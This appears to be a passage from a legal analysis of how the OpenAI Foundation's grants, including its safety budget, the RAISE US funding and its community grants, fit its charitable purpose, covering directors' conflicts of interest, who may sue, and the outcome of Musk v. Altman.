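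A budget of 5%, or $50 million, may be close to what the Foundation spends now. It has not published a figure for model safety, one of four areas that share at least $130 million for AI resilience. If each area received an equal share, model safety would get about $33 million, or 5% of the $665 million in programme funding the Foundation has announced for 2026.

A legal challenge to the 5% budget would probably fail. The directors could point to the company's spending, the committee's oversight and the limited number of good applicants. The challenge would be stronger if the Foundation's experts had warned that independent testing was badly short of money, and the board had rejected good proposals without discussing them. Even then, a judge would be more likely to tell the directors to reconsider than to set a percentage.

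Spending nothing on safety would not automatically be unlawful. A single year without safety grants would prove little, particularly if the committee had enough staff and was stopping unsafe releases. A policy of never funding safety would be harder to defend, because the Foundation controls OpenAI Group but not other developers.

A claim of breach would become plausible if the directors spent nothing on safety and knew the committee lacked the staff or information to oversee the company. Delaware judges treat conscious disregard of a known duty as bad faith, which the business judgment rule does not protect. In California, a lawyer could also cite *Queen of Angels* to argue that the Foundation had stopped carrying out its primary purpose.

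The directors could greatly reduce this risk without spending much. A committee with expert staff and full access to the company's models would be better evidence that the directors were pursuing safety than $50 million in outside grants made while the committee had neither. The company's agreements with the attorneys general require it to provide, free of charge, the staff the Foundation reasonably needs.

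The result also depends on what counts as safety. A board that funded no work on AI models might still fund defences against pandemics engineered with AI's help. Zaremba includes both in his programme, and a judge could reasonably treat both as ways to stop AGI from harming people. A critic who claimed that such a board spent nothing on safety would therefore have to explain why only work on the models should count.

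### Moral arguments for a larger safety budget

The main legal critics have argued about control of the company, not about what share of the grants should go to safety. Not for Private Gain argues that the Foundation should give faster and choose the most important opportunities, but it doesn't specify a percentage for safety. People who want the money to go mainly to safety usually give moral or strategic reasons.

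The Counterfactual, for example, proposes a strategy for spending the Foundation's wealth, and the money Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate, on AI safety. It argues that expanding existing fellowships and research groups would not be enough. Such arguments concern where the money would do the most good. Governments and drug companies already pay for medical research, whereas few funders have both the wealth and the interest to support independent work on AI safety.

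That could be a good reason for the directors to give more to safety, but it does not legally require them to. The judge in the Buck Trust case held that showing charitable money would achieve more elsewhere is not enough to redirect it.

Moral arguments don't always favour spending on safety. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges the Foundation to spend tens of billions of dollars a year. One commenter on the post acknowledged that it is harder to give well in less established fields such as AI safety than in global poverty and public health. Favouring the more established fields could lead the Foundation to buy malaria nets, which its purpose probably doesn't permit. The directors might therefore be morally wrong to spend only 5% on safety and still be acting lawfully, or might do a great deal of good with a grant they had no authority to make.

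### Why loyalty is a stronger legal ground

Directors owe a charity a duty of loyalty, which means they must put its interests ahead of their own and those of any other organisation they serve. A grant can fit the charity's purpose and still breach this duty. To decide whether it did, a judge would look at who approved the grant, who gained from it and whether the terms were fair, and would not have to rank safety against medicine. A conflict of interest would also make the court less deferential to the directors, because under *Oberly* they would usually have to prove that the transaction was fair.

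Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also vote on the company's board, where they must usually weigh the mission against the shareholders' financial interests. Their divided loyalties matter most when the company stands to gain from a grant.

Some directors also have business interests connected to OpenAI. Not for Private Gain counted six among the ten in office in early September 2026. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. The two newest directors at that time, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead financial companies that also buy from OpenAI. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo own shares.

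These ties alone would not make an ordinary grant disloyal, but they make it harder for those directors to claim independence if someone challenges a grant that helps OpenAI's business.

OpenAI presents the close connection between the Foundation and the company as an advantage. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Taylor's argument that as the company succeeds, the nonprofit's stake will be worth more and the nonprofit can spend more on philanthropy. The article also mentions Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies and uses its stake in them to fund research. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board.

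Taylor's argument doesn't justify using the Foundation's money to pay the company's expenses. Suppose the Foundation spends $100 million on something that OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid for. The company saves $100 million, but the Foundation owns only about 26% of the company. Leaving aside taxes and the Foundation's rights to more shares, about $26 million of the saving belongs to the Foundation and $74 million to the other shareholders. The charity is about $74 million worse off, even if the project is a good one.

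### RAISE US

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched the workforce nonprofit RAISE US in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) describes it as a $500 million effort, with funding from companies including Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Bank of America. OpenAI's support came through its Foundation, and *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (Chalfant, 2026) lists both the Foundation and Anthropic among the backers.

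The work fits the Foundation's purpose well, since the certificate permits support for related economic initiatives. Not for Private Gain objected to the Foundation paying for it, arguing that the Foundation fails to deliver fully on its mission if it spends money on things the company "can and would have spent on itself". It said the nonprofit's job was to preserve OpenAI's charitable purpose, not to act as an ordinary public relations or government affairs department.

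Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the company would have done without the Foundation. If OpenAI Group had planned to join RAISE US and the directors had the Foundation pay instead, the other shareholders gained at the Foundation's expense. If the company would not have contributed, the Foundation paid for work that might otherwise have received less money. Other companies paid for themselves, which is some evidence that OpenAI Group might have done so too.

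The Foundation could reply that it had announced its $250 million jobs programme the month before, and that RAISE US was an obvious partner. That would be a good answer if the board's records showed that the programme's staff had recommended the partnership on its merits, but a much weaker one if the company's lobbyists had negotiated the deal and then asked the charity to fund it. Not for Private Gain reports no explanation from OpenAI for the choice.

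Another proposal could cost the Foundation much more. OpenAI has reportedly suggested that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. If OpenAI Group issued new shares for this, all its shareholders would share the cost in proportion to their holdings. If the shares came from the Foundation, it would lose nearly a fifth of its 26% stake while the other investors lost nothing. OpenAI has not said which it intends. Directors who approved taking the shares from the Foundation would find it very hard to show that this was fair to the charity.

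### Grants that promote or protect OpenAI's products

Catherine Bracy, the head of TechEquity, has accused the Foundation of using community grants to create customers. In Vox's *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI* (2026), she called its plans to help communities understand and use AI "a market building opportunity". OpenAI did not respond to Vox's request for comment.

The Foundation partly answered this in October 2026, when it described its second community fund as "product-agnostic" because grantees can use any company's AI tools or none. It said applicants had described a range of AI products they used or wanted to learn about. That neutrality makes the grants much easier to defend than free ChatGPT subscriptions would be. OpenAI may still gain from the grants, because some people who learn to use AI will choose ChatGPT, but a charity is allowed to do work that incidentally helps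 a business.

Giving grantees this freedom helps answer the charge of disloyalty but weakens the grants' connection to AI. The Foundation could address both problems by requiring grantees to do some work on AI while letting them choose the product.

Bracy also doubts that scientists funded by the Foundation can be independent. She asked what would happen if its medical research showed that Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at discovering drugs, and compared such funding to tobacco companies paying for research on nicotine. The comparison is too strong for the public health datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen say these will be broadly available to researchers, so OpenAI's rivals should be able to use them too. They also describe "blinded competitions" for AI models that predict how drugs behave in the body, and the blinding should make it harder to favour OpenAI's entry.

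Her concern is more serious for research on AI's harms, because the results could damage OpenAI directly. In late 2025, OpenAI introduced a $2 million programme for such research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that some observers welcomed it, but others called it "grantwashing". The critics thought small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent work while leaving the largest risks unaddressed.

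Outside testers could face even more pressure, because they need access to OpenAI's models as well as money. The company controls the access, and the Foundation's board, which has nearly the same members as the company's, controls the grants. A tester who found an embarrassing flaw might fear losing both. The Foundation could reduce that fear with grants that last several years and don't let OpenAI block publication.

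The Foundation could also let Kolter and Christiano, the two directors without a vote on the company's board, decide on grants for testing and alignment. They would sometimes have conflicts of their own. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, and Kolter teaches at Carnegie Mellon. If either institution applied for money, the director connected to it would have to leave the decision to the other.

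A conflict of interest could also make a small safety budget unlawful even if the amount alone would not. Suppose emails showed that the board had cut spending on independent tests from $50 million to $10 million because the results might hurt OpenAI's planned stock market listing. The attorney general would have to prove only that the directors made the cut to protect the company, not that $10 million was too little for safety.

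## Who could enforce the limit, and has a court tested it?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can take the OpenAI Foundation to court over its grants. Its directors can probably do so in California, and a donor can in rare cases, but the public can't. No court has decided whether any grant fits the Foundation's purpose. Elon Musk's lawsuit came closest to that question, and it failed in May 2026 because he sued too late.

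### Why the public cannot sue

The Foundation is meant to benefit all of humanity. If every beneficiary could sue, anyone who disliked a grant could make the Foundation defend it in court, and the legal costs would come out of money meant for charity. Judges therefore turn away people whose only complaint is that a charity has misused money held for the public. They make an exception for someone with a "special interest", such as a member of a small, definite group that the charity serves. A resident of a charity's retirement home might qualify, but someone who wanted the Foundation to fund more AI safety research would not.

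A group that applied for a community grant and didn't get one also can't sue on the ground that its work had more to do with AGI.

If only the attorney general can sue, a bad grant may go unchallenged because the office never hears about it or has more urgent cases. California relied on its attorney general alone until *Holt* in 1964, when Traynor allowed some other people to sue. He did so partly for this practical reason, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026) explained in Musk's case in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. He saw no reason why others should not supplement the attorney general's power, but he still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.

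Members of the public can complain to an attorney general, who is free to ignore them, and many people complained about OpenAI's restructuring. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2024, urging him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control after talks with the California and Delaware attorneys general's offices, though it is hard to tell how much the letters contributed.

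### Directors, donors and relators

California lets a charity's directors sue, and they know more about its grants than any official does. In *Holt*, three of 26 trustees could continue their case even though the attorney general had declined to support them. Justice Traynor did not expect directors to harass a charity with lawsuits, because they are few and have a duty to manage it. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which covers breaches of a charitable trust, gives the same right to directors, officers, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. If that section applies to a Delaware corporation like the Foundation, any one of its 11 directors could ask a judge to stop a grant.

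A dissenting director would have more difficulty suing in Delaware. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no shares sue on behalf of a for-profit corporation. Members of a nonprofit have a better claim to sue on its behalf, but OpenAI's original certificate and bylaws were inconsistent about whether it had members. A director who wanted to challenge a grant might have to argue about that inconsistency first.

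Former insiders have fewer rights. Musk and Shivon Zilis, both former members of OpenAI's nonprofit, accused it of self-dealing under section 5233 of the same California code, which covers transactions in which a director has a material financial interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rejected this claim because neither was still a member. Current directors can use section 5233, but only if they bring the attorney general into the case. The section would rarely apply to an ordinary community grant, but it might apply if the Foundation bought chatbots from Sierra, the company Bret Taylor runs. A director who resigned in protest over such a deal would probably lose the right to challenge it under this section.

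Donors traditionally had no right to sue, because they had given the money away. The American Law Institute's 1959 restatement of trust law left the person who created a charitable trust off the list of people who could enforce it, but the current restatement includes that person. California judges had already moved toward letting donors sue. In a 2005 case that Gonzalez Rogers followed, a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, with the money to go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the gift's conditions. The donor claimed that UCLA had failed to appoint a qualified person, and the court allowed the suit.

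This right depends on what the donor asked for. Under the restatement, a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for its general purposes does not. A donor who specified in writing that a gift to OpenAI was for alignment research could therefore sue in California if the Foundation spent it on a jazz archive. The claim would cover only that gift and perhaps whatever the Foundation had bought with it, so few donors could use it to challenge the health programme.

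A relator is a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name. The relator usually pays for the case, while the attorney general keeps control of it. This arrangement can help an attorney general who has a good case but too few lawyers.

Musk and Zilis asked Bonta for relator status. His office refused on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a filing in Musk's lawsuit. The refusal letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), said their proposed action would not serve the public interest of Californians. It added that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for himself, whereas a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome. Two months before the refusal, he and other buyers had offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets, and he owned a competing company,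 xAI. Musk asked the office to reconsider, but it replied in June that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

These reasons concern Musk's fitness to represent the public, not whether OpenAI had misused charitable property. An applicant with no business interest in AI would have a better chance. But the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners might face a similar question about their own interests, because they had asked Bonta to move OpenAI's assets to new or existing independent charities, and some of them were existing charities.

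### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in August 2024 without Bonta's support. His main claim relied on his own gifts, which Gonzalez Rogers later put at about $38 million. He gave most of the money in 2016 and 2017, then paid OpenAI's rent until September 2020. He argued that the gifts created a charitable trust because he had made them on two conditions, that OpenAI would publish its technology as open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Neither condition concerned which causes the nonprofit should fund.

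In late 2024 Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's planned conversion until the trial. He had no signed gift agreement, only emails. In one from September 2017, he threatened to stop giving unless his co-founders firmly committed to the nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and refused the request. But she thought the public would suffer serious harm if tax-deductible donations paid for a conversion to a for-profit company, and she offered an early trial. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), read her order to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

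Of the rulings in the case, the order came closest to interpreting the purpose clause. To decide where the public interest lay, Gonzalez Rogers looked to the certificate of incorporation and quoted its 2015 wording about funding AI technology. She did not interpret that wording in detail or compare it with the 2020 clause, so the order only slightly supports the argument that the older purpose still governs OpenAI's assets.

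OpenAI then asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject Musk's claims without a trial. It argued, among other things, that he had given the money for OpenAI's general purposes, consistent with its charter and mission, and so had created no separate trust. If OpenAI was right, the certificate would be the main limit on how it could use his money, as *Denckla* suggests. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a trial was needed to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions. She rejected the idea that a condition has no legal effect if it matches what the charity already does. The ruling would therefore help a donor who gave to OpenAI specifically for AI safety, even though OpenAI already worked on safety.

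Gonzalez Rogers's answer on jurisdiction matters more for the Foundation's present grants. OpenAI argued that section 5142 did not apply to it because Delaware law governs the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation. She disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office and activities there, and the alleged breaches had happened there. The ruling makes it more likely that a Foundation director could sue under section 5142, but it is one federal trial judge's view of who may sue, and California courts don't have to follow it. She did not decide which state's rules a judge should use to interpret the charitable purpose.

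The three-week trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors "You can't steal a charity" and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said the gifts had carried no conditions and that Musk wanted to damage a competitor.

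Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the result depended on whether he should have known about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him proposed terms for the for-profit arm in 2018, and that Musk had written in 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

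On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had filed both of his remaining claims against OpenAI, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). She said substantial evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

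Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Advisory juries are rare, and their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, according to the law professor Shari Diamond in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeal judges would therefore focus on the trial judge's decision about timing. If they reversed it, a court would still have to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust and whether OpenAI had breached it.

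### What the case left undecided

The lawsuit produced no finding about what OpenAI's purpose permits or requires. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories were "not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. OpenAI may be a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jury did not decide that. It also did not find that Altman had taken charitable property, despite what Musk has written since.

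No ruling in the case addressed the choice of grants. The judge did not say whether medicine counts as one of AI's "associated benefits", whether the Foundation must fund safety research, or whether an unrestricted grant needs a link to AI. She had no reason to, because Musk's complaint concerned the nonprofit's technology and corporate form. Even if he had won completely, the court might have removed Altman from the board and ordered the transfer of a great deal of money without answering these questions.

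The jury's finding about Musk's delay does not prevent an attorney general from suing. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the office could still challenge the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's technology to its for-profit arm until early 2029. Each new grant starts a new period, so if the Foundation funds a trial of an old vaccine in 2027, for example, it will not be able to cite Musk's delay as a defence.

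The trial put evidence on the public record, including Zico Kolter's account of the safety committee and Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grantmaker. A regulator could use that testimony without having to prove anything about Musk's donations.

### Supervision since October 2025

The 2025 agreements gave both attorneys general regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. Not for Private Gain found no public information on how often the two sides have met or what they discussed, so it is unclear whether either office has privately questioned any of the community grants.

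The group's clause-by-clause review of the agreements, from September 2026, mentions no inquiry into the Foundation's grants. It marks OpenAI as "presumed compliant" with paragraph 6 of the California memorandum, which contains the promise to follow the certificate. But it treats that paragraph mainly as a promise to keep charitable assets in California and does not check individual grants against the charitable purpose. Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit after the July 2026 cyberattack both concerned the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

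Officials can also check the Foundation through its routine filings. Its federal tax return lists the larger grants and briefly describes the purpose of each. Charities registered in California also report to the attorney general every year, and OpenAI's lawyers say it told the office about its 2019 restructuring in one of these reports, in November 2020. The filings show where the money went more clearly than why the directors thought a recipient fitted the charitable purpose.

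The agreements also require the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. According to Not for Private Gain, the company had not published one by early September 2026. The first anniversary of the restructuring was 28 October 2026.

OpenAI Group must do the reporting, and the agreements do not require it to justify each of the Foundation's grants. Not for Private Gain still expected the first report to feature the grants prominently, since philanthropy is the part of the nonprofit's work that OpenAI most likes to discuss. The group wanted the company to explain why the spending furthers the mission, whether it is fast enough, and whether it goes to the most important opportunities. Its eight main topics are other matters, such as the safety committee's staff, the directors' divided loyalties and the effect of a stock market listing on nonprofit control.

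A list of grants would meet few of these requests. A short explanation of how each programme fits the certificate would be more useful to a regulator, particularly for the community grants. The Foundation could publish one without waiting for the company.

### What a regulator could ask for

An attorney general would normally start by asking for documents. The most useful would be the grant application, the staff's recommendation and the minutes of the meeting where the directors approved the grant. In court, the office could demand an accounting, a full statement of what a charity received, what it spent and why. The California agreement also lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, so a shortage of specialists in AI or medicine need not prevent a review.

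If a programme fell outside the charitable purpose, the usual remedy would be an injunction, a court order to stop it. This would protect money not yet spent without punishing anyone for a reasonable mistake. A judge could also declare what the purpose clause means and leave the directors to change their plans.

Getting the money back would be harder. Under Delaware's corporation law, a transfer of property is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it. A food bank that accepted a grant in good faith could probably keep it, and may have already spent it. The directors could in principle have to repay the loss, but Delaware lets a corporation's certificate protect them from damages for carelessness. That protection does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a director who knowingly approved a grant to help OpenAI win customers would run a much greater personal risk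 than one who misread the phrase "associated benefits".

Judges remove directors only for serious misconduct. An attorney general might ask for removal if the board had hidden conflicts of interest or ignored a court order, but would be unlikely to do so over a few doubtful grants. The transfer of assets that the 2025 petitioners wanted would go much further than removing directors. OpenAI said the request was unjustified because it depended on unfounded legal claims. A judge would be very reluctant to break up the country's largest charity over its grants when an injunction would solve the problem.

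Regulators have several reasons not to challenge a grant, even when they doubt that it fits the charitable purpose. Their staff and budgets are small compared with OpenAI's, and the Foundation would pay for its defence with charitable money. Both attorneys general are elected, and a lawsuit to stop payments to a food bank or an Alzheimer's laboratory would be hard to explain to voters. The attorneys general also have to deal with the same directors about the safety of OpenAI's models, which their public statements suggest they consider more urgent.

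An attorney general who sued could also lose, and if the judge held that the purpose permits any grant that benefits humanity, the Foundation could rely on that ruling for the rest of its $25 billion programme. While the clause's meaning remains uncertain, an attorney general can use the threat of a lawsuit to obtain better records or a change of policy. A cautious attorney general would therefore wait for a case with clear facts and a large amount of money, or one that involved a conflict of interest.

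### One community grant, step by step

Suppose the Foundation makes an unrestricted $200,000 grant to a food bank in California. The announcement praises the food bank's work and does not mention AI. A lawyer in the attorney general's office notices the grant on the Foundation's tax return and doubts that it fits the Foundation's charitable purpose.

The lawyer would probably raise it informally first, perhaps at one of the regular meetings, and ask for the file. The file might show that the food bank planned to use AI to predict which neighbourhoods would run short of food, and that the Foundation's directors chose it for that reason. If so, the inquiry would probably end there, even if the food bank later spent the money on a van. A judge would probably accept an honest decision based on a real plan, although the Foundation would have been wiser to make the plan a condition of the grant.

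The file might instead contain only a sentence saying that strong communities will benefit from AI, which would fit almost any charity. The office could then write to the Foundation, set out its reading of the certificate, and ask how the directors intended to choose groups in future. The Foundation would have good reason to cooperate. It could avoid a public argument about its purpose with very little effort, by promising to record a specific link to AI for every later grant.

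If the Foundation refused, the attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court for breach of paragraph 6, and would have to show that the grant fell outside the purposes in the certificate. The Foundation would probably answer that the clause permits it to share the benefits of AI, and that its money is one of those benefits. The judge would decide for herself what the clause means. Under the AI-linked reading, the attorney general should win, because the food bank would do the same work if AI did not exist.

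The food bank would probably keep the grant, which is about a millionth of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025. The judge would have little reason to make the directors repay the money unless they had acted in bad faith. The judge's interpretation of the clause would be the most important part of the judgment, because the Foundation would have to consider it before approving similar grants, including one for a conventional drug trial.

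For that reason the attorney general might prefer to challenge the whole first round of community grants, worth $40.5 million, rather than one food bank. A larger case would justify the expense and show whether the directors had a consistent method. But it would be harder to prove, because some of the 208 groups may have had good plans for AI, and the judge might have to examine the groups one at a time.

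If emails showed that the Foundation had chosen the food bank because its director was a prominent critic of OpenAI, the attorney general could argue that the board had spent charitable money to protect the company's reputation. The board members would have to explain their motives under oath, and the judge could consider ordering repayment even if the food bank's plan for AI was real.
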